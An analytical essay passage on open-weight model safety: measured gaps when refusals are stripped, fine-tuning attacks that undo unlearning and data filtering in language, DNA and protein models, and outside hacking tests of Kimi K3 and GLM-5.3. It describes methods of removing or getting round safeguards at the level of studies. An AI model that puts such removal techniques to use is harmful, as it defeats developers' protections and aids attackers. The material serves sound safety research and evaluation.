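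A copy without safeguards will answer requests that the original would refuse, but an ordinary user may still lack the skill to use the answers. In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices using leading models with their safety classifiers turned off completed the main tasks no more often than novices without AI. I expect hacking to be different, because software can carry out many of the steps itself.

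 The models can run commands, read the results and try again, so the user has less left to do by hand.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much danger refusals hide. They work at FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, and their measure rests on a model's "effective dangerous capability", its capacity to give accurate and usable answers to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference removal makes:

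safety gap = *D*(safeguards removed) − *D*(safeguards intact)

Here *D* is the effective dangerous capability. Measuring it directly would take realistic questions about weapons and attacks, with answers written by experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They multiplied two simpler measures instead:

*D* ≈ accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of harmless questions related to dangerous fields. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing, as judged by another AI model. The team used a language model to generate 283 such requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about hacking.

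They tested Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The table gives the results for biology. The values of *D* are approximate because they come from multiplying the rounded rates the team published.

| Model and parameters | Compliance, intact | Compliance, stripped | *D*, intact | *D*, stripped | Safety gap |
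|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2% | 67% | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3% | 85% | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 18% | 99% | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 75% | 92% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 43% | 99% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
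| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 20% | 100% | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 21% | 98% | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The team could not apply the same removal method to the 405-billion-parameter model, so its stripped figures come from a second method, which generally produced less compliance in the other Llama models. The second method worked on every Llama size, and the stripped *D* under it rose with each increase in model size, from 0.33 for the smallest model to 0.68 for the largest.

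Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow, which is broadly right, although it doesn't widen with every increase in size. The gap is smaller for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than for the 8-billion one because the intact 70-billion model refused less often. This smaller gap isn't reassuring, since the 70-billion model with its safeguards removed was more capable than the 8-billion one with its safeguards removed.

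The intact Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a *D* of 0.50, while the one with 72 billion had a *D* of 0.18 because it refused more. With safeguards removed, the smaller model's *D* was 0.60 and the larger model's was 0.82. A developer who tested only the intact versions would have wrongly concluded that the larger model was much safer to publish.

Some tests of an intact model are still useful. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy. With or without them, the Llama models' accuracy rose from 57% at the smallest size to 85% at the largest. The questions were harmless, and the team scored the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, even if the model would have refused to answer. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about a stripped copy's knowledge by testing the intact model, provided the test doesn't count refusals as wrong answers.

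Some people remove safeguards without intending to. Dombrowski and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on harmless conversations, many of which contained explicit refusals. After training on 50 of these conversations, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from refusing nearly every biological request to complying with 74% of them. A company that adapts a model for customer service could unknowingly publish a copy with some of its safeguards removed.

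Multiplying accuracy by compliance assumes that a model is as good at dangerous questions as at harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues accept that this may overstate the danger. A model that answered every question by guessing at random among four choices would have a *D* of 0.25, because it would get 25% of the answers right. Both model families are also now old, and their safeguards were ordinary refusal training, without the defences that researchers have since designed to survive tampering. The pattern in compliance still seems to hold, though. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's restrictions in 2026 and found that it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

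Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate the safety gap before they train a model, when they can still change its size or training data. A developer who finds a large gap after release can only warn people about it.

### Evidence of harm

A large safety gap shows that a stripped model would help with more harmful requests. It is harder to establish whether people have done more harm as a result. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attacks that use AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in such attacks across several sectors since September.

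The attackers used software built for authorised security testing, which has an AI model look for weaknesses and exploit them largely by itself. The NCSC attributed the low cost to the wide availability of this software and to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models that run as a service. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network.

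The NCSC also stressed that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. The tools made attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. The attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

This is good evidence that AI is helping attackers, but we can learn very little from it about stripped copies. Attackers may use open models without removing their safeguards. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks in OpenAI's study, and requests from security-testing software may look legitimate enough for other intact models to accept them too. Attackers who bought resold access did not need downloaded weights. Martin doesn't say how many attackers used open models rather than resold access, or how many had altered a model. Even a count of attacks with stripped models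 would not show how many the attackers could have carried out without them.

The size of the overall rise is also uncertain. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding far more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. Both reports can be right if attackers now use AI for some attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand.

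None of this shows that stripped models are harmless either. Developers can't monitor downloaded copies, and the victim of an attack usually sees the traffic that reaches its network but can't tell which weights produced it. One would expect a lack of documented cases if stripped models were harmless, but also if attackers used them often and investigators rarely found out.

The NCSC's point about price is relevant to capability tests. Developers mostly set thresholds around what a model newly enables someone to do, so making an existing attack faster and cheaper may not cross one. But a criminal who can afford to try a thousand networks instead of ten will find more unpatched ones. Reporting the cost of each attempt, as AISI's tests do, gives some warning of this that a success rate alone does not.

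### Why people want unrestricted models

Many people have ordinary reasons for wanting a model that does not refuse. Security testers attack systems with the owner's permission, and a model often can't tell their requests from a criminal's. The subscription service that Mills describes advertises itself for security testing and for generating training data. According to 商傳媒, it is aimed at developers who find the safeguards on leading closed models too cautious.

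Safety researchers also need models with their safeguards removed. FAR.AI had to make some to measure the safety gap, and OpenAI and Thinking Machines made their own for testing. Tse and colleagues list being able to imitate attackers realistically as one benefit of open weights. The developer of one removal tool, who regards refusals as censorship, told Stokel-Walker that removing them simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, a researcher who helped explain how refusals work inside a model, said he felt "a bit torn" about the results.

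Some of these uses do not require a copy that anyone can download. A research group can usually make its own, and a hosting site could ask security testers to identify themselves before downloading one. Tse and colleagues suggest similarly limiting downloads of original models to approved users. For stripped copies, such a check would mostly block ordinary users, and only until someone with access posted the file elsewhere.

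## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data: Deep Ignorance and Evo 2

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss before release to see what others could turn it into. Developers could also try to build a model that regains little dangerous capability when retrained, so that a low score on a capability test stays roughly accurate after release. Researchers call this tamper resistance, meaning how well a safeguard survives changes made by someone who has the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it onerous.

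### Safeguards trained into a finished model

Early attempts added the resistance after a model had finished its main training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and tried to make it lose expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer attacks. They began with "unlearning", which is further training that scrambles how a model represents unwanted material and leaves the rest alone. Unlearning was already known to be fragile, so they then rehearsed the attack. In each of 750 rounds they simulated an adversary fine-tuning the model for 64 steps (a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text), checked how far the attack had succeeded, and adjusted the original weights so that it would succeed less next time. In simplified form, they looked for the weights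 *θ* that minimise

*a* × *R*(attack(*θ*)) + *b* × *G*(*θ*)

Here *R* measures how far the model recovers under attack, averaged over the rehearsed attacks, and *G* measures the loss of general ability. The constants *a* and *b* set the balance between them. The second term is needed because a model full of random numbers would resist tampering perfectly but be useless.

The team measured the result with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is harmless in itself but closely related to hazardous knowledge. Guessing would score 25% on average. On the biology questions, the original Llama model scored 70.5%. The protected model, called TAR, scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, while models protected by other methods returned to between 61% and 66%. TAR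 also lost an average of 10.6 percentage points on tests of general knowledge, a large loss for a developer to accept.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then repeated some of the attacks on TAR and on a similar defence called RepNoise. They used the released models and the original settings, but ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. Of three attacks on TAR, the original team had reported that two failed completely and one partly succeeded, at about 45% accuracy. Those results fell within the range Qi and colleagues saw. But the best run of each attack passed 60%, close to the original Llama model's accuracy, so an attacker who fails once may succeed by running the attack again.

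Other small changes also raised TAR's scores. An earlier version had scored at chance when graded only on which answer letter it rated most likely. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat format and had people read the full answers. They also fine-tuned TAR on text that its developers had chosen as safe to keep, and most of the lost accuracy returned. Because that text did not contain the dangerous facts, the model had probably retained them all along.

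Qi and colleagues also objected to averaging results across attacks. In the version of the paper they examined, the developers had tested TAR against 28 attacks, 20 of which were variants of one approach using one dataset. Only two used a common form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and that both teams found to break the defence. The average depends heavily on which attacks are included, and a real attacker would use whatever works. Qi and colleagues therefore ask developers to report the worst result over many attacks and repeated runs. They quote a claim that TAR withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but in the current version of the paper the developers claim hundreds.

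### Deep Ignorance

If unlearning mostly hides dangerous knowledge, a developer might do better never to teach it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried this at a scale large enough for a proper test. A team from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford filtered such knowledge out of the text for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of documents, and then trained models from scratch.

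Deep Ignorance aimed to remove the kind of biology that WMDP covers. A language model first listed key terms from 24,453 documents on those subjects. Software searched every training document for the terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, then judged whether each remaining document was about the unwanted subjects or ordinary biology. Because the word search had already cleared most documents, the classifier used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips.

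The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The baseline model was trained on unfiltered text. For the "strong" filter, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase, but the team used the classifier in a short final phase to keep more ordinary biology. Both filters removed a good deal of harmless text, which O'Brien and colleagues regard as an engineering problem that better classifiers can reduce.

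WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right. Deep Ignorance removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. It also introduced a version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the other choices.

The filtered models scored at about chance on the second version. On ordinary multiple choice, they scored lower than the baseline but higher than a model protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful examples. The team found no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. On these tests, filtering was about as good as the best existing defence.

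The difference appeared when the team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text from the field it had filtered out, over about 10,000 steps. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted attack better than the alternatives in every comparison but one. The exception was an attack that interferes with a model's internal signals while it answers, which worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions.

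O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. The filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Qi and colleagues recommend essentially this test for telling whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden, and the filtered models passed it. The test also matters for companies that adapt a model for ordinary business and don't intend to weaken its safeguards.

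The attack lasted 10,000 steps, though other researchers have since described that figure as roughly what recovery takes. Either way, it comes from four fine-tuning runs with a few settings. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such tests give only a lower bound on what a better attacker could recover.

#### What the filter did not stop

Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information that a user supplies in the prompt. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on biology abstracts, asking each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

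O'Brien and colleagues note that if dangerous information is easy to search for, a person could find it without the model, which limits how much the model adds. This is a fair point about a single fact but less convincing for a long project, where much of a model's value lies in reading many papers and working out how they apply. A release test that allows no documents or search tool would not measure that value, and the browser was one of the things that helped gpt-oss most in biology.

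Deep Ignorance also tested teaching models false biology, by mixing documents rewritten to contain errors into the final phase of training. The researchers expected this to strengthen the filter, but it did not. The false documents often raised the models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can remove, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help from almost any text. Bengio and colleagues conclude that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

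Hacking may be the hardest case for filtering, because the skills for attacking software overlap heavily with those for securing it and with programming in general. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. A developer who deleted everything useful to an attacker from the training data might be left with a poor coding model, which few customers would want. So even a very durable filter for biology would do little about the attacks that the NCSC reported.

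### Putting the missing viruses back into Evo 2

Developers of biological models were already filtering their training data when *Deep Ignorance* appeared. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences, much as a language model is trained on text. It can predict the effects of genetic changes and generate new sequences. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi) so that the public model would not help people design or alter dangerous human viruses.

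In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone could restore the missing ability. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of harmful viruses that infect humans and kept 12 more for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on viruses that infect only bacteria, which the original training data had included. The control matters because any extra training on viral sequences might help a little. The team withheld its code and some details of its methods.

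The first measure was perplexity, which describes how surprised a model is by a sequence:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each letter that actually came next. DNA has four letters, so a model that gave each the same probability would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.

| Version of Evo 2 | Median perplexity, 110 training genomes | Median perplexity, 12 unseen genomes |
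|---|---|---|
| As released | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on bacterial viruses | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The released model was barely better than guessing, which suggests that the filter worked. Fine-tuning on human viruses greatly improved performance on the genomes used for fine-tuning, but much of that gain could be memorisation. On unseen genomes the gain was small, and the difference from the control was not statistically significant. The abstract reports the improvement over both other versions without mentioning this.

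The second measure tested how well the models could identify mutations in the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein that help the virus escape antibodies. No version of the model had been trained on a SARS-CoV-2 genome. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen non-escape mutation, so guessing would score 0.5. The released model and the control did no better than guessing. The version fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, and an existing specialised tool scored 0.8.

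Black and colleagues conclude that leaving out data is unlikely to be a fully robust safeguard, though their results support this only weakly. The model regained some ability, including on a virus it had never seen, but a person who wanted these predictions would have done better with the specialised tool. The team also had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have limited its performance, and did not test whether it could generate viral sequences. They also could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned, because nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

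*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also from 2025, gives further reason for doubt. In tests of genome models, excluded knowledge came back quickly in some cases, such as when it carried over between species of the same genus. The released models also already contained some relevant signals, which simple methods could extract without retraining.

#### A comparison with unfiltered models

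*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026), by a team from AISI, Oxford and other institutions, has since supplied the missing comparison for a related kind of model. The team trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins. They could therefore define recovery exactly, as the point at which a filtered model matches an unfiltered model of the same size.

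The filter worked, and it worked better on larger models. One task was to predict how mutations affect a protein. From the smallest model size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. These results alone would give a developer good reason to be pleased.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had left out, which restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common data-centre chip, and cost $47 to $79. By the same measure, recovery for the next largest model, with 650 million parameters, cost about $15. The cost rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues say it could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They trained each model only once,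 so the exact trend is uncertain. Their tests also measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

### Why the results look so different

O'Brien and colleagues describe their filter as the most tamper-resistant safeguard yet, while Maiwald and colleagues call theirs "not durable". The experiments differed in several ways that affect how to interpret these conclusions.

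| | Language models | Evo 2 | Protein models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest size tested** | 6.9 billion parameters | 7 billion | 3 billion |
| **What the developers left out** | Documents on hazardous biology and much nearby text | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Viral proteins and, in the strictest version, close relatives |
| **Material for the attack** | 24,453 documents, 305 million tokens in total | 110 genomes | The missing proteins, up to 1.3 billion tokens |
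| **Measure** | Answers to exam-style questions | Prediction of sequences and of escape mutations | Prediction of sequences and of the effects of mutations |
| **Unfiltered model for comparison** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Outcome** | Strong resistance compared with earlier defences | Slight recovery | Nearly full recovery |

The amount of computing explains surprisingly little of the disagreement. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. That puts the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models at about 13 billion billion operations, and the most compute-intensive recovery in the protein study at 14 to 24 billion billion. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that repeating the attack on a *Deep Ignorance* model would cost about $50 in rented computing, and less than $100 in any case. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare filtering with. O'Brien and colleagues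 compared it with defences that had failed within a few hundred training steps, while Maiwald and colleagues compared it with what an attacker could afford.

O'Brien and colleagues write that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run a few thousand more at very little extra cost. They hope that the difficulty of getting the data will hold attackers back. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they suggest that a good set of documents for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. The $200,000 figure is a loose guide, since it also covered test questions and two other fields. Hazardous material might be harder to assemble than these harmless stand-ins, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

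The problem is worse for biological models, because most of the data left out of training is in public databases. Evo 2's developers excluded viral genomes from its training set, but others can still obtain them. Maiwald and colleagues do not count the cost of finding and preparing sequences, and consider this reasonable for protein models. They therefore suggest controlling access either to the models or to the most sensitive data. They also found that models mostly became good at a family of viruses only by training on that family. Restricting new data on a few dangerous families might therefore work even if the rest stays public, though it would also burden vaccine researchers.

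The size of the training set probably explains much of the gap between Evo 2 and the protein models. Black and colleagues had 110 genomes to train on, while Maiwald and colleagues could train on everything they had removed. The slight recovery in Evo 2 is therefore poor evidence that its filter was strong, since 110 examples may be too few to teach a model general patterns.

The choice of measure also matters. A protein model is useful to the extent that it predicts sequences well, and fine-tuning trains it directly on that task. A language model trained on scientific papers has to use them to answer questions it has not seen, which is harder to learn from a modest amount of text. In either case, an attacker's real goal may be harder still.

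### Larger models and stronger filters

Most of what researchers know about filtering comes from small models. Thinking Machines' Inkling has about 140 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Work in 2026 has looked at how the effect of filtering changes with model size, but only in models much smaller than Inkling.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Earlier teams had removed whole documents, but Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases. Many harmless pages contain a few sentences with the targeted knowledge, and this method keeps the rest of the page. The largest filtered model was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents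 were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. The gap grew with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues report that another team has seen the same trend up to 5 billion parameters.

Losing more of a capability at first does not guarantee that the loss will be harder to undo. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the word-level filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method. Undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* would suggest. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to relearn medicine, whereas in the protein study that share rose with model size on the main measure. Nobody yet knows which pattern would hold for a model of Inkling's size, which may learn a lot from a few examples, including the few that a filter misses.

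In November 2026, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added a step to filtering, again using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then, once every 50 steps of pretraining, used some of the removed text to make the model worse at predicting medical writing. With the largest model, which had about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. This was a 20-fold increase, compared with threefold in the smallest model, with hardly any loss of general ability.

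The improvement is tiny in dollars, which shows how little a ratio means without a price. By the same rule of thumb and the prices in the protein study, training a model of that size on 2.09 million tokens costs a few cents. That isn't directly comparable with the $50 for *Deep Ignorance*, because the models were smaller and the end point was different. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered one did, but on medical exam questions their suppressed models were still behind the filtered ones well after that point.

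Developers have not clearly adopted any of this for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. OpenAI's cuts to the biology data for gpt-oss brought no clear benefit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering adult content and personal information out of the training data for Beam, a recent language model, but leaves tailored detection of individual harms for future work. Filtering has to happen before the most expensive part of training, so a developer who finds a mistake afterwards may have to pay for the whole run again.

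### Reporting durability as a price

Any safeguard will fail against enough effort, so a release test that only calls a model "tamper-resistant" omits the most useful information, which is how much effort the model can withstand. Qi and colleagues compare model safeguards to household safes. One standard rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers understand that the safe can still be opened, and they can decide whether 15 minutes is enough.

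For a model, the equivalent is the cheapest way to restore a given capability:

*K*(*c*) = min (computing + data + labour), over every attack that restores capability *c*

The report has to include the capability *c*, because partial recovery may cost far less than full recovery and may be all an attacker needs. It also has to include the tools the attacker may use, because a filtered model that costs $50,000 to retrain might give much the same help for free to someone who pastes in the right papers.

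Researchers usually report durability in steps or tokens of fine-tuning, which measure only computing. The studies of filtering suggest that computing is the smallest part of the cost of undoing it. Labour costs are harder to estimate and are probably falling. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filters slow or deter adversaries without blocking them, and that AI systems which write and run code reduce the skill needed to retrain a biological model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, makes a similar case for safeguards in general, arguing that once an AI agent can do the engineering, the remaining obstacle is mainly expense. A cost estimate from 2025 may therefore be too high for 2026, and a developer who relies on one should measure the cost again.

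Testers can also misjudge what it costs to restore a capability at the time of the test. If an attack restores it for $5,000, the true cost is at most $5,000, but a failed attack does not establish a minimum cost. Qi and colleagues recommend precautions, such as repeating attacks with new seeds and using well-tested software, that help testers avoid mistaking a weak attack for a strong safeguard.

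As an invented example, suppose a developer tried forty attacks on a filtered model, five times each, and reported that the cheapest way to restore it to the level of an unfiltered model cost $30,000, including $29,000 for data and expert time. The developer also reported that the filtered model reached half that level without any retraining when it was given documents. A government could use these results to judge which groups have the money and experts to carry out the attack, and whether half the capability is already too much. It could judge neither if the developer reported only that the filtered model had passed.

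A retraining cost of $30,000 might stop nearly every individual user, but even that would protect less than it seems to, because only one group has to pay it and post the retrained weights for everyone else. The cost therefore has to deter whoever is most willing to publish the weights, and that group may have no interest in an attack.

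## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: outside tests that could not stop a release

An attacker does not need to retrain an old model if a stronger one will soon be free. In the summer of 2026 two Chinese companies supplied stronger models, Moonshot AI with Kimi K3 and then Z.ai with GLM-5.3. Government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan, along with Anthropic and the security firm Irregular, tested one or both models. Only the outside assessment of Kimi K3 came out before the planned release of the weights.

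### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published the results of a joint test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The institutes relied mainly on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each of its 41 tasks concerns a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. A program checks which of 16 abilities the attack achieves, from reaching the faulty code to making the target run any code the attacker chooses. The score is the share of these abilities achieved across all tasks, so a model can score fairly well without completing a single attack.

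Kimi K3 scored 32% and did not reach that last stage in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in about 20 on average. In The Last Ones, the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly below the most recent frontier models. A government can use that comparison to judge the size of the American lead, but not what an attacker would gain from Kimi K3's weights. The institutes had tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, a form the public can't use. Before Kimi K3, the best hacking model that anyone could download was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 in the network on average. Kimi K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from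 attempting any of the attacks in the tests.

Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, but it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had done this before, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. If its true success rate were 10% and its attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 14 tries for a three-in-four chance of at least one success. But one success in ten attempts is also compatible with a true rate below 1% or above 40%.

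Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes could run only a few tests, and they estimated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They described its abilities but made no recommendation about the weights. By late August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called Kimi K3 the open-weights leader.

### The assessment of GLM-5.2

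CAISI had only just finished testing GLM-5.2, the model that Kimi K3 overtook. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and CAISI released it on 17 July, a month after the weights.

Z.ai had published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, so outside tests mattered more than usual. CAISI judged the model about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. GLM-5.2 also solved 39.3% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, while GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%.

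GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests that CAISI wrote, even when CAISI added publicly known prompts for getting around refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked it to build working attacks step by step. The refusals apparently depended on how a request sounded. Someone who uses a model as a hacking agent seldom needs to state a malicious purpose, so refusals of this kind mostly stop people who are careless or open about their intent.

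CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, but it tested the model only with its built-in safeguards in place. It described the safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone who hosts the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI did not train the model further to see whether its hacking ability would improve, although Z.ai was about to do similar training.

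### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

On 14 August, five weeks after the date on CAISI's assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai would release the model publicly in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Z.ai gave launch partners early access and said it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is not fully independent, but Baptista and Chen quote nobody who disputes his claim.

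Z.ai described the hacking ability as partly a surprise. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says under the heading "Emergent Cyber Capability" that the ability developed faster than the company expected. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts could be true if, as the DeepLearning.AI article suggests, Z.ai meant to make the model better at finding flaws and its ability to exploit them rose further than the company had aimed for.

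ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names some of the organisations that worked with Z.ai on tests, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security companies Qi An Xin and Venustech. The tests found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. The findings were useful to those projects and strong evidence of what the model could do, but they don't show that its safeguards would hold. Z.ai had already posted more than 2,400 of them on a disclosure site by the day of the announcement, so they were not a result of the delay.

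Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. In *GLM-5.3*, an article on a German site for IT professionals, Cornelißen (2026) points out that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and had set up separate systems to screen requests for risk and monitor what the model does. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the screening, the monitoring or the programme for verified users. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the published model.

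The published model has 753 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion of them for each token. Its licence is close to the permissive MIT licence, with one unusual clause requiring any company that sells access to models and earns more than $10 billion a year to pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Some confusion about size and licence probably comes from GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters and an ordinary MIT licence. The review clause might lead the largest cloud companies to add protections, but it does not apply to small sellers such as the company that offers subscriptions to stripped models, and criminals will ignore it.

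### What later tests found

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after its weights came out. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

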